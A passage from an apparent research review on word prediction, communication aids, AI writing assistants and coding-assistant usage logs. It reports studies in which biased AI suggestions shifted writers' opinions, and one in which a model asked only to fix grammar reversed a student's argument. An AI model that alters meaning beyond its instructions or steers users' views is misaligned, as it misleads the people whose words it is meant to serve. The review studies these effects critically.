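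Simulation works best for comparing predictors on the same text. Cai and colleagues used it to measure how much the previous line of a conversation helps prediction, and how much accuracy suffers when a gaze typist selects neighbouring keys by mistake. With 13% of the characters wrong, accuracy on the crowdworkers' replies fell from 74.4% to 44.5%, but training the model on simulated typing errors raised it to 60.9%. *Parameter Efficient Tuning Allows Scalable Personalization of LLMs for Text Entry* (2023) compared three ways of adapting a language model to an individual eye-gaze typist. The most accurate was prompt-tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and learns a small set of additional parameters. Without simulation, these comparisons would have required someone with ALS to type a great deal.

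Replays can also include real typing errors. Adhikary, Berger and Vertanen (2021), in *Accelerating Text Communication via Abbreviated Sentence Input*, played back recorded taps from phones and watches, leaving out the spaces and half of the vowels inside words. Their software recovered 70% of 6,631 sentences without error, and the right sentence was among its top three guesses 80% of the time. In a separate study, people using the method got the sentence they wanted 68% of the time, so the replay's estimate of accuracy was reasonable, if somewhat optimistic.

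Questions about attention need a better model of the user. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (2026) criticises earlier simulations, including that of Kristensson and Müllners, for manually specifying eye and finger movements instead of modelling them as part of the user's decisions. Designers can still use the simpler methods to decide how many candidates to show (KWickChat's savings stopped improving at around five) or to drop an idea that would save even a perfect user very little.

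## Experiments in which people type with predictions

Real typists, unlike simulated ones, spend time reading predictions, checking for the right word and selecting it. Venkatagiri (1993) had one typist without a disability enter sentences collected from 16 people. The typist repeatedly scanned a list of 15 predicted words and selected the right one as soon as it appeared. According to Trnka, McCaw and colleagues in *Word Prediction and Communication Rate in AAC*, this saved nearly 50% of the keystrokes but was not significantly faster than typing letter by letter. If the total time was the same, each key press took about twice as long on average.

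### Keystrokes saved and time lost

Koester and Levine (1994) had people with spinal cord injuries and people without disabilities type with a head stick or a hand splint. The two strategies were to check the predictions after every key press and to type two letters before checking. Predictions made the people without disabilities moderately faster and the people with injuries much slower. Trnka and colleagues attribute the difference partly to experience. The injured participants were expert letter-by-letter typists, and predictions slowed them to the pace of the novices.

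In their own experiment, Trnka and colleagues let people use the predictions however they liked. Twenty-eight adults without disabilities copied transcripts of phone conversations on a touchscreen keyboard. To imitate the pace of AAC, the keyboard accepted no input for 1.5 seconds after each key press. On three separate days, each person typed without predictions, with a basic list and with an advanced list. The basic list showed recently used words and filled any remaining places with dictionary words in alphabetical order. The advanced list came from a language model that used the previous two words to predict the next.

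| | No prediction | Basic list | Advanced list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per key press | 2.26 | 2.59 | 2.95 |
| Keystrokes saved | – | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Savings possible with perfect use | – | 25.5% | 55.6% |
| Words per minute | 5.15 | 5.62 | 8.17 |

Predictions increase speed only if they save enough keystrokes to make up for the slower key presses:

saving needed = 1 − (time per key press without predictions / time per key press with them)

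To make up for slower key presses, the basic list had to save 13% of key presses and the advanced list 23%. The basic list saved only a little more than that, so people typed 9% faster. With the advanced list they typed 59% faster, even though each key press took longer. They also trusted the advanced list more, and achieved 94% of its possible savings compared with 78% for the basic list.

These participants had little experience of word prediction, and none had spent years typing letter by letter on such a slow keyboard, so predictions had less of an established habit to disrupt than with Koester and Levine's expert typists. Trnka and colleagues also don't report how accurately people copied the conversations, so the gain in speed could have come with more errors or fewer.

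Pressing a key on a phone takes so little time that predictions can save less of it. *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) cites a copying experiment by Quinn and Zhai (2016) in which suggestions did not increase typing speed. People typed faster when the keyboard hid low-confidence suggestions than when it always showed some. In Arnold and colleagues' own experiment, with 109 people, suggestions increased typing speed overall. The benefit was smaller for people who normally typed faster, and some of the fastest typists were slower with suggestions.

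### SpeakFaster

Cai and colleagues tested SpeakFaster, which expands initials into sentences, in simulation and with users. When the intended sentence was not among the first five candidates, the simulated user spelled out more letters or replaced a wrong word until the intended sentence appeared. In simulation, SpeakFaster saved 65.7% of motor actions (key presses and clicks), compared with 48.2% for the word predictions of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. According to the paper's abstract, SpeakFaster saves 57% more motor actions than traditional predictive keyboards, but these two rates imply 36% more, and the body of the paper gives 30–40%.

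Nineteen people without disabilities used SpeakFaster and Gboard on a tablet. Nine typed with one index finger and ten typed however they liked. In the scripted dialogues, they entered sentences shown on the screen. In the unscripted ones, they answered an experimenter's questions in fewer than ten words each time.

SpeakFaster raised the keystroke saving rate by 56.4 percentage points in scripted dialogue and 45.0 in unscripted dialogue. Overall speed did not change significantly. On average, people were 13% faster when copying and 10% slower when writing their own replies, with wide variation between individuals. Choosing a phrase took three to six times as long as the usual interval between key presses. Working out the initials also lengthened that interval, by 52% in scripted dialogue and 87% in unscripted dialogue.

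People who type with their eyes have more to gain. Two men with ALS, both experienced gaze typists, tried the system:

- The first man practised for about four hours and then took part in a lab study. He copied sentences at 6.54 words per minute, compared with 4.05 on his usual type of keyboard, an increase of 61%. In unscripted dialogue he reached 6.38 words per minute instead of 4.37, but with so few sentences the difference was not statistically significant.
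- The second man entered 27 phrases over six days, at an average of 10.4 words per minute. His baseline was 8.1, from 856 messages in his everyday life over six months. The comparison is not quite like for like, because he wrote the 27 phrases in test dialogues with an experimenter.

The first man took between 3.5 and 5 seconds to press each key by gaze. In the scripted dialogues, SpeakFaster saved him about 11 seconds of key pressing per word and added about 5 seconds of reading, selecting and waiting. But the two men saved only 32–36% of keystrokes, about half the simulated figure. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to user errors, including mistakes in selecting phrases. When the first man asked for alternatives to a wrong word in the scripted dialogues, he found the right one 58% of the time, compared with 71% in simulation. The researchers conclude that he sometimes did not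 choose the correct word when it was on the screen.

The 19 tablet users completed 65% of their unscripted sentences, and a larger share of their scripted ones, from initials alone, without spelling out or replacing any words. The first man with ALS did so for 67% of his unscripted sentences and 78% of his scripted ones. The unscripted shares are close to the two-thirds that the simulation predicted, but they include any sentences for which the person settled for a near match or misread one.

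Because the dialogues were scripted, Cai and colleagues could check for errors. Among the 19 tablet users, the word error rate did not differ significantly between SpeakFaster and Gboard. It rose from 1.6% to 2.5% for the one-finger typists and fell from 4.0% to 2.9% for the others.

The first man with ALS did less well. In a supplement to the 2023 version of the paper, Cai and colleagues report that six of the 18 sentences he copied with SpeakFaster differed from the ones on the screen. His word error rate was 15.4%, compared with zero for the 12 sentences he copied on the ordinary keyboard. The team's speech-language pathologists classed two of the errors as major and four as minor, such as incorrect grammar.

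The wrong-acceptance share is 2 in 18, or 11%, but with so few sentences the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%. Adjusting his speed for errors as Wobbrock describes, but with the word error rate, reduces his advantage from 61% to 37%. He might still reasonably prefer the faster system, especially if he can correct a misunderstanding in his next sentence.

### Copying and composing

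Cai and colleagues could count this man's errors because they had chosen the sentences he was to type. They give no error rate for his unscripted replies. One of the opening questions was "What kind of music do you listen to?" Suppose a user types "ilpm" for "I like punk music" and selects "I like pop music". A researcher would recognize this error in a copying task, but in free conversation would see a sensible answer to the question.

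Copying also fixes the target text, so people can make errors but can't change their minds about what to say. Someone composing a reply may see "pop" and decide that it's close enough, or remember that they like pop too. Cai and colleagues observed several unscripted replies that took more actions than typing every letter would have. They think this was probably due to user errors and changes of mind. The simulated savings for unscripted replies correlated reasonably well with the actual ones (0.64, compared with 0.91 for scripted sentences). But like Yang and Kristensson, the researchers treated the sentence each person finally entered as the intended one, so the simulation also misses errors that people didn't notice.

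Copying tasks introduce their own distortions because people have to keep looking back at the text. Before each part of their experiment, Arnold and colleagues had participants copy a practice sentence, and anyone who used no suggestions had to repeat the exercise. Forty-eight participants had to repeat it, and many of them reported that they often or almost always used suggestions on their own phones. The researchers suspect that dividing their attention while copying discouraged people from using suggestions. If so, copying experiments may underestimate how much people rely on suggestions when they write for themselves.

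Kristensson and Vertanen had called for more composition tasks in 2014, but Arnold and colleagues found that few studies had followed their advice. The retyping and dictation that Gaines and colleagues describe should reveal slips that the writer would still recognize. These methods are much less likely to reveal that a suggestion changed the message, because a person who has been persuaded to use "pop" will write "pop" again. To detect such a change, researchers need either a record of what people thought beforehand or a comparison with people who saw different suggestions or none.

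### When suggestions change what people write

Arnold and colleagues compared typing with and without predictions in an experiment with 109 people. Each participant wrote "specific and accurate" captions for 12 photographs on a phone keyboard. For four of the captions, the keyboard always showed three suggested words. For another four, it showed them only when the model's confidence was high, and for the remaining four it never showed any. The model was trained on other image captions but had no access to the photographs.

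The researchers called a word predictable if it would have been among the keyboard model's top three predictions before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions. Captions averaged 14.6 words without suggestions and 13.9 with suggestions always visible. Always showing suggestions reduced the average number of unpredictable words per caption from 6.7 to 5.6 and raised the share of predictable words from 55% to 61%.

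The captions may be shorter because a suggestion can lead a writer to skip a word. Someone about to write "a green tennis court" sees "tennis" suggested after typing "a", taps it and leaves out the colour. In an exploratory analysis, people used about 0.3 fewer adjectives per caption when suggestions were always visible. Saving effort does not fully explain the shorter captions, because people wrote the longest ones when they had to type every letter.

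The suggestions did well by the usual measures. People generally typed faster and made fewer typing mistakes with them. Only a third of the captions were written without suggestions, but these made up 73 of the 124 captions that contained a typo. When asked which version of the keyboard helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, participants chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one with none 20 times.

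Suggestions can also change the opinion that a text expresses. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos asked 38 people to choose four restaurants or similar places, give each a star rating, and then write a review of each on a keyboard that offered words and short phrases. The researchers skewed the phrases to be more positive for two of the reviews and more negative for the other two. They called the phrases "shortcuts" so that people would not take them as advice about what to write.

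Other people then rated every sentence for positive content on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with the positive phrases and 0.98 with the negative ones, a difference about three-quarters as large as that associated with one extra star. The amount of negative content did not change significantly, possibly because even the "negative" phrases were mildly positive on average. Participants also made more favourable comments about the positive phrases. A designer who relied on these comments would have chosen the version that made the reviews more positive.

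Such a bias can arise without anyone intending it. In a separate test, Arnold and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of reviews at each rating from one to five stars. In 164 of 263 cases, its suggestions at the beginning of a sentence still sounded more positive than what the original reviewer had written.

More recent experiments use large language models, which can suggest a whole argument. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Mor Naaman and colleagues report two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, while an assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. The results appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

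On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had seen the biased suggestions were afterwards almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who had written alone. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that this was true even of people who used none of the suggestions. Three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Naaman told Scientific American that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

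Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave people more freedom in how they used the AI. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. About half of the 55 either did not use it to write or used it only lightly. Among those who used it heavily, the number of essays that took neither side was nearly 70% higher. Heavy users were also more likely to say their essay was less creative and not in their own voice.

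The chatbot may well have pushed these essays towards neutrality, but the experiment can't show how much of the difference the chatbot caused. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the chatbot write the essay.

In a second study, Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had drafted in 2021, along with expert feedback on each draft. They had three AI models revise the essays. The models changed the essays more than the students had in their own revisions, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. The researchers measured change by comparing numerical representations of the texts, which mixes changes of argument with changes of wording.

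In an example that is easier to interpret, a student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Asked only to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The revision is grammatical, but it reverses the student's reason and no longer supports the conclusion. The students never saw these revisions, so the study measures how often the models changed the text, not how often a writer would have noticed. All three models were also small and inexpensive, and newer ones may follow such an instruction more closely.

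### Error, influence or improvement

The student would surely have rejected the reversed sentence about self-driving cars, so it is an error of meaning. The person who left out "green" probably wouldn't have minded, since the caption is still true, though less specific than the researchers had asked for.

The restaurant reviews are harder to classify. Participants had rated the restaurants beforehand, which gave the researchers a rough measure of their opinions. The reviews differed significantly between the two sets of phrases, but the ratings participants gave after writing did not. Some people may therefore have published a warmer opinion than they held. But a three-star rating can fit many different reviews, and a phrase about friendly staff may have reminded someone of a detail they were glad to include.

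For the essays on social issues, whether a sentence says what the writer means can depend on when someone asks the writer. A person who starts out supporting the death penalty might reject a sentence against it before writing the essay and endorse the same sentence twenty minutes later. Researchers who asked only at the end would classify the sentence as intended, while those who asked only at the beginning would classify every change of mind as an error, including changes made for good reasons.

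*Reactive Writers* (2026), an interview study of people who wrote with an AI assistant, describes a participant who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The assistant kept suggesting criticisms, such as fake news and harassment, and the participant accepted them because "they weren't wrong". Another participant had also moved away from their original position but was comfortable with the result, because they could have rejected any suggestion. These people read the text and agreed with it, so "influence" seems a better word than "error". They might still have written different essays if the assistant had offered equally accurate points in favour of social media. Such influence is particularly concerning when someone else has chosen its direction without telling the writer.

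Suggestions can influence people who don't accept them. Some people used none of the biased suggestions, yet their opinions still moved. Because their acceptance rate was zero and they had no wrong acceptances, even a perfect check of every accepted word would have missed this effect.

Some changes are welcome. Few writers would want their typos back, and people short of ideas may ask for suggestions because they hope to write something different. *When Stereotypes GTG*, a 2024 study of gender bias in co-writing, used suggestions designed to steer people either towards stereotypes or away from them, and many writers might welcome the second kind. But a change that helps one writer can be bad for writers as a group. *Technohybridism* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted writing, cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which ideas from an AI made stories more alike, although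 readers found the individual stories more creative. The same review notes that most such studies cover a single session or a limited sample. It is therefore unclear whether people who write with suggestions every day learn to resist them or gradually stop noticing what they would have written without them.

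## What people who use communication aids, and their listeners, report

Most participants in the typing experiments could speak, so a slow or wrong sentence had little effect on them outside the experiment. People who rely on a communication aid face both problems in daily life. In *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), 12 AAC users tried live suggestions from a large language model. One tool lengthened short replies, another answered biographical questions and a third wrote requests for help. According to Gaines and Vertanen, the system expanded single words into complete sentences, using the conversation so far and background information about the user.

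Most participants usually found the suggestions very or extremely useful, although sometimes none of the four was suitable. They thought the phrases could save them time and physical and mental effort, and they found the requests for help especially useful. They also felt it was important that the phrases reflect their own style and preferences. Someone who says nearly everything through a device has few other chances to sound like themselves. "Could you possibly help me with my coat?" and "Coat, please" get the same result, but a friend would know which one sounded like the speaker.

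AAC users also worried that if they relied on AI-generated replies, people would think they couldn't communicate or didn't want to make the effort. *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2025) cites this finding from earlier work by Valencia and others.

### What a slow reply costs

According to *‘What I Think about When I Type about Talking’* (Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson, 2025), people who type with one finger or a mouse are usually about as slow as gaze typists. At 10 words per minute, a ten-word remark takes a minute. In that time, the other people in the room can say about 150 words and may have changed the subject.

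Delay can also change what a message conveys. *Why So Serious?* has a lead author who lost his speech at 15. He types quickly on a phone, but often finds that the moment for a joke has passed before he finishes typing it. A joke that arrives after the subject has changed can confuse people, even if every word is the one he intended.

Weinberg and his colleagues interviewed seven AAC users about humour and then had five try four interfaces for making quick jokes. University of Maryland's *The AI That Tells a Joke With You* describes the two extremes: one lets the user select parts of the conversation for the joke to build on, while "Full-Auto" produces a complete joke with a single click. When timing was critical, participants were willing to give up some control for speed, whereas AAC users in earlier research had hesitated to leave such decisions to AI. The test involved only five participants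 and one kind of remark, so it provides little evidence about other conversations, but it's a good reason not to assume that users always want the most exact wording.

Slowness also affects how others judge the speaker. Weinberg and colleagues cite research by Higginbotham and others in which how competent an AAC user seemed depended on how well their timing matched their partner's. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (Mao, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied people who have difficulty with language after brain damage. One woman said that people turn to her husband for answers, although she can speak if they wait. Another said that people sometimes just turn around and leave.

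*Using AAC to Tackle Difficult Conversations* (Thompson, 2024) summarises a 2013 study by Morris and colleagues of AAC users' experiences with medical providers. Several participants said that a physician had moved on to another topic before they finished composing their message. All the participants had met providers who made inappropriate assumptions about them, typically about their cognitive abilities. A cautious user who never gets to mention a symptom could still have a perfect record for accuracy, because an unfinished message can't contain a wrongly accepted suggestion.

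### Which faults listeners minded most

Many communication aids let people write sentences in advance and speak them with a few key presses. A stored sentence may not quite fit the conversation, so the user has to choose between speaking it at once and taking time to edit it. Hoag, Bedrosian, McCoy and Johnson studied this choice in experiments with people who serve the public. In two of them, 96 sales clerks watched scripted videos of a customer using a communication aid in a bookshop, then completed a questionnaire about their attitudes. Later experiments were set in a cinema, a convenience store and a hair salon.

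McCoy, Bedrosian and Hoag (2010), in *Implications of Pragmatic and Cognitive Theories on the Design of Utterance-Based AAC*, summarise the results. The customer delivered a flawed message after about 4 seconds or a suitable one after about 90. The examples in this table are invented:

| Message | Example | Delay | Listeners' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | "I'd like an Italian cookbook. An Italian cookbook, please." | 4 seconds | Most favourable |
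| Too much information | "I'd like an Italian cookbook for my sister, who has just learned to make pasta." | 4 seconds | In between |
| Too little information | "I'd like a book." | 4 seconds | In between |
| Suitable | "I'd like an Italian cookbook." | 90 seconds | In between |
| Partly irrelevant | "I'd like an Italian cookbook. My haircut is on Friday." | 4 seconds | Least favourable |

Listeners preferred a 90-second wait to a quick message that was partly off the subject. They preferred quick repetition to the wait, even when the customer first asked for time with a short phrase. The ranking of the three middle messages varied with the setting. Partly irrelevant messages also made the customer less likely to get what they had come for.

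McCoy and colleagues concluded that a communication aid should make relevant sentences easy to find and irrelevant ones hard to select by accident. Their prototype arranges stored sentences to follow the order of a familiar event. In a restaurant, for example, the user sees greetings first, then sentences about drinks, then sentences about starters.

The clerks were watching a video, so they had no other customers waiting. They also didn't know the customer. A friend might wait more patiently, or guess why the haircut came up.

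The clerks could tell that a remark about a haircut didn't belong, but they could not have known that a customer who asked for a French cookbook wanted an Italian one. They would presumably have rated the mistaken request as highly as the right one. A language model that uses the conversation as context is likely to avoid the haircut remark but may still suggest the French cookbook. Listeners might therefore be happier with its suggestions even if just as many were wrong.

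Waller and colleagues write that when a stored sentence doesn't quite fit, people either use it because it is "good enough" or write a new one. Speed can matter most when ordering in a restaurant or shop, where stored phrases are often enough, but conversation with friends also calls for flexible and personal language. Their prototype, GenieTalk, makes old sentences easier to adapt. If it offers "I went home last night in a taxi", the user can select "night" to keep the first five words, then type a different ending. Waller, who has used GenieTalk occasionally since 2019 to support her own speech, liked being able to scan a few suggestions close to where she was typing.

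### When accuracy matters more than speed

*What stakeholders with neurodegenerative conditions value about speech and accuracy* (Fried-Oken, Kinsella and colleagues, 2024) reports how 66 people with neurodegenerative diseases responded to six hypothetical situations involving brain-computer interfaces, which let people communicate through signals recorded from the brain. One theme in their answers was that the progression of a disease may also affect how people balance speed against accuracy. People may feel differently once they depend on such a device.

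*Communication Matters*, a review of devices for people with ALS, reports that patients consider 15 to 19 words per minute satisfactory, while one common type of brain-computer interface reached only 2 to 5 in recent studies. Patients were still mostly very satisfied with the interfaces. The review concludes that for people who are locked in (conscious but almost completely unable to move), speed matters less than being able to communicate at all, and reliably.

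Even a yes or no answer could be crucial to these patients, for example in a decision about life-prolonging treatment. If a device identifies the intended answer correctly 70% of the time, asking the question 15 times and taking the majority answer would raise the accuracy to about 95%, provided the mistakes are independent. Few people would want to answer 15 times to order coffee, but an undetected error about treatment is so much more serious that even 95% may be too low.

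### Errors that people with aphasia noticed

Aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, affects about a third of stroke survivors. It can make people choose the wrong word even when they know what they mean. One participant in a study by Mao and colleagues said "Monday" when she wanted to meet on Wednesday, and she described her fear and guilt about such mistakes.

The study had 11 participants. The researchers interviewed seven, then had four of those seven and four others try four prototypes in two one-hour video sessions. The researchers operated the interface while participants spoke or typed. The first prototype produced a picture of what the person had entered and prompted them to check it. One woman entered "chocolate and a soup", but the system treated this as "chocolate in a soup" and showed a chocolate drink. A waiter who relied on the picture would bring one item instead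 of two.

The system showed a picture, so the woman could see the mistake before anyone acted on it. Another participant said "Sunday" and got a picture of an ice-cream sundae. She saw this as a point in the system's favor, because she hadn't realized such a misunderstanding could happen. She found the extra steps tiring but thought they were necessary.

Other prototypes changed the meaning while tidying the language. A woman who wanted to thank her friend for treating her to dinner typed "Michelle thnk you the diner last niht". The correction tool produced "Michelle thank you at the diner last night", which has better spelling but refers to a place instead of the meal. A man dictated that he had gone to London "for to eat", and the diary tool wrote about celebrating Eid there. When a revised sentence mentioned the sushi instead of Eid, he called it "a really good sentence".

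A summary that the user liked is harder to judge. A man with severe aphasia described a visit to a statue of Mary in fragments about candles, praying and the statue being nice. The model turned them into a short paragraph that ended by calling the moment "a memorable part of the visit". He was pleased that it had organized his words. The mistaken summary about Eid also contained the word "memorable", so the word may reflect the model's usual phrasing more than either man's opinion.

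These examples show that such errors happen and matter to the people involved, but not how often they happen, because participants could complain only about errors they noticed. Someone who misreads a suggestion and accepts it won't know to report the error, so interviews leave out the uncaught errors needed to calculate a catch rate. This is a particular concern with aphasia, which can impair reading as well as speech. Several participants found the suggestions too long or complex, even with sentences of about ten words.

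Small samples add to the uncertainty. If a problem affects 22% of AAC users, there is about a 5% chance that nobody in a random sample of 12 has it, and the people in these studies were not a random sample. The share of users who have encountered a problem also differs from the share of messages that contain it. Mao and colleagues' prototypes used GPT-3.5 Turbo and DALL·E 3, so current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

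Interviews can reveal things that a log would misrepresent. One man said that after several failed attempts to make himself understood, he would give up or agree with the other person even if that wasn't what he meant. When he agreed, a log would record the agreement but not that he meant something else.

### A model trained on one person's messages

An obvious way to give users suggestions in their own style is to train the model on what they have already said. Tobias Weinberg, the lead author of the study of jokes, tried this on himself. He saved everything he typed to other people for seven months, trained a language model on it, and then used its suggestions in daily life for three months (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026, *I, Robot?*).

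He knew that the app was recording his conversations, so he avoided swear words and certain jokes. Before training the model, he also removed expressions that he didn't want it to produce on its own. The resulting model was "well-behaved" but reflected only part of his personality. If researchers used the same messages to simulate keystroke savings, they would measure how well the software predicts what he was willing to have recorded.

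The model was good at imitating one user's multicultural way of speaking, but it sometimes suggested intimate details from his life in inappropriate situations. A model that has more personal information about a user therefore also needs more information about the listener. A suggestion can be true, in his style and close to something he has said before, yet still be something he would never tell the person in front of him. If it were scored on similarity to his past messages, it would score highly anyway.

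Weinberg also designed the software, types on a full keyboard and has no cognitive impairment, so his experience may differ greatly from that of someone who types with a switch. The app recorded which suggestions he accepted and rejected, but the researchers did not measure how much effort he spent reading them. His account is most useful for what only he could observe, such as the jokes he listed that he had decided not to type.

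### Who is the author?

Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, object to some uses of language models on different grounds, questioning whether the message comes from the user at all. They argue by casuistry, which compares a new ethical case with a similar one that people have already judged.

They draw a comparison with facilitated communication, in which a helper holds and supports the hand of a person who cannot speak while that person points to letters. The technique supposedly reveals abilities that the person could not otherwise express. In blinded tests, which control what the helper knows, the messages overwhelmingly came from the helper. Professional bodies, including the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, advise against the technique or prohibit it.

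Griffiths and colleagues argue that a language model, or the person who writes its instructions, can take the helper's place. In their first demonstration, someone chats about the rain and a planned pub crawl, and ChatGPT produces friendly replies without any input from an AAC user. In the second, it makes small talk from a profile of a woman in Mansfield who likes Marvel comics and Manchester City. The profile might be accurate or might contain a carer's assumptions about her. In both cases, a listener could believe the words were the user's own.

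The comparison holds well for the first demonstration, because the replies don't depend on anything the user thinks. A test like those used for facilitated communication would show this. If only the user saw a photograph of a dog and someone asked what was in it, the model's answer would be a guess. The system would still score very well on efficiency metrics, with a keystroke saving of 100%, because the user performs no actions.

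An automatic reply that rain can be gloomy may well match the user's opinion, and if so it contains no error of meaning. But the user still hasn't said it, and a listener who believes the user has is mistaken about who is taking part in the conversation. Checking messages for accuracy would not detect this mistake.

The comparison with facilitated communication is much weaker when the user reads several suggestions, understands them and chooses one. In SpeakFaster, the user also supplies the first letter of every word. If the user saw a dog in the photograph, the letters and the choice would normally carry that information into the message. Griffiths and colleagues themselves distinguish a user who understands and consciously chooses a message from one who doesn't understand its content or purpose, and they don't claim that every aid with a language model amounts to facilitated communication.

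People often help each other find words. When one of the women with aphasia is stuck, her husband asks questions such as "Do you mean chicken?" The order is still hers because she can say no. A suggestion on a screen works in much the same way if the user can understand it and can reject it without too much effort. Rejecting it is harder for someone who would need three minutes to type the alternative. Weinberg and colleagues point out in *I, Robot?* that rejecting or editing a suggestion often takes a disproportionate effort for people with limited physical input. Such a person may know exactly what a sentence means and still choose it mainly because a better one would take too much effort to produce.

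Children who are learning language through a communication aid may not be able to judge the suggestions at all. Griffiths and colleagues write that these children sometimes need time to work out what they think, as well as time to enter it. In an example they adapt, a therapist discusses a photograph with a child, asking how the child felt, who the story is about and who else is in the picture. The child selects "nervous", "me" and "Mom". A language model could turn the photograph into a fluent story with far fewer key presses, but Griffiths and colleagues expect that having a model write the stories for children would hamper their language and social development. This is plausible, but testing it would require following children for months or years. Such a study might find that the children who produced the most fluent sentences learned the least.

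## Usage logs from coding assistants and agents

Studies of communication aids usually involve small groups. Coding assistants have millions of users, and the software can log every suggestion and what the programmer does with it. Because these logs cover ordinary work, they are good evidence of what programmers accept and keep, but they contain much less evidence of whether the code did what the programmers wanted.

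### Acceptance and perceived productivity

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub looked for the measure in GitHub Copilot's logs that best matched programmers' own sense of their productivity. They emailed a survey to 17,420 people using a free preview of Copilot and linked 2,047 responses to four weeks of each person's usage data.

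The survey had 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each person's average rating became their productivity score. One statement was about whether Copilot made their code better, but none was about whether an accepted suggestion later turned out to do the wrong thing.

The logs recorded how many suggestions each person was shown, how many they accepted, and how many were still in the code after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes. The researchers counted a suggestion as "mostly unchanged" if the edits amounted to less than a third of it. On average, Copilot showed each person 1,872 suggestions, of which they accepted 504 (27%). Ten minutes after acceptance, 241 were unchanged and 382 were mostly unchanged.

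Ziegler and colleagues then correlated these measures with the productivity scores. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Correlation with productivity score |
|---|---|
| Accepted, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.22 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.17 |
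| Mostly unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of suggestions accepted | 0.04 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of suggestions accepted | 0.00 |

The acceptance rate came first, although the researchers had expected retention to do better, because a programmer who accepts a wrong suggestion and then deletes it has wasted time twice. On reflection, they thought the result made sense because a suggestion can be a useful template even if the programmer rewrites most of it, and it may help more than a correct line that saves only a few keystrokes. They also expected that, after a while, programmers would think of an accepted suggestion as part of their code and would not connect later changes with Copilot.

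The choice of denominator explains much of the gap. Someone who accepts two suggestions in a month and keeps both has a retention rate of 100%, but Copilot has hardly helped them. When the researchers divided retained suggestions by the number shown instead of the number accepted, the correlation with perceived productivity was 0.22, almost as high as for acceptance. Perceived productivity seems to depend mainly on how often Copilot offers something usable, and much less on what happens to it afterwards.

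Ziegler and colleagues say the acceptance rate is suitable for "coarse-grained monitoring" of a coding assistant, for example to compare small changes to the model behind it. They do not recommend it as the only measure of quality, and they point out that its correlation of 0.24 with perceived productivity leaves most of the variation unexplained. (Squaring the correlation gives about 6% explained.) Perceived productivity can also differ from the time people actually save.

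They describe an easy way to inflate the acceptance rate, which is to split each suggestion in half and show the second half only after the programmer accepts the first. Suppose programmers accept 30 of 100 suggestions. If the suggestions are split and programmers accept both halves of the same 30, the assistant shows 130 pieces and they accept 60. The rate rises from 30% to 46%, although the accepted code is the same.

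The acceptance rate also varies with when people work. Among users in the United States, it was 21.2% during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. People who mostly programmed at weekends accepted more suggestions in general, and people accepted fewer when they worked at times that were unusual for them. The suggestions may have suited weekend projects better, or the users may have been less demanding.

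This does not undermine the use Ziegler and colleagues recommend. If a company shows two versions of a model to similar people doing similar work, a higher acceptance rate for one version is some evidence that people find it more useful. The rate is weak evidence about errors of meaning, because a programmer who never noticed the mistake in the 30-day function would have had no reason to lower any of the 12 ratings.

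### Acceptance depends on the user

Sahoo and colleagues proposed a strong acceptance rate for Ansible Lightspeed that excludes suggestions people accept and then discard. Among the 3,910 people who had used the assistant on more than one day, users accepted 40,938 of 62,099 suggestions, or 65.9%. They left 61% of the accepted suggestions untouched, changed less than half of another 14%, changed half or more of 7%, and deleted 18%. The strong acceptance rate was 49.1% after excluding the deleted and heavily edited suggestions, and a few hundred with small edits that changed the module name.

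The stricter rule removes about a quarter of the acceptances, including many that probably should not have been counted in the ordinary rate. It also removes some suggestions that did what the user wanted. In 346 of the 1,710 accepted suggestions with an edited module name, the user only shortened the name of the right module. In hundreds of others, the user replaced one module with another that could do a similar job.

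Even the stricter rate is well above Copilot's 27%. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the difference to the model being built for one language, which is plausible, but the two products also trigger suggestions differently. An Ansible user types a description of a task and presses Enter to get the code, while Copilot offers code whenever its software determines that a suggestion might be appropriate. People are presumably more likely to accept code they have just asked for.

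*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that acceptance depends on the person. The study compared accepted and rejected suggestions on dozens of features, using 66,329 logged interactions from 113 developers who worked on 12 projects at a large technology company over six months. Accepted suggestions tended to come from developers who had accepted a larger share of the suggestions they saw over the previous week. A suggestion's length and its similarity to the preceding code did not clearly distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones.

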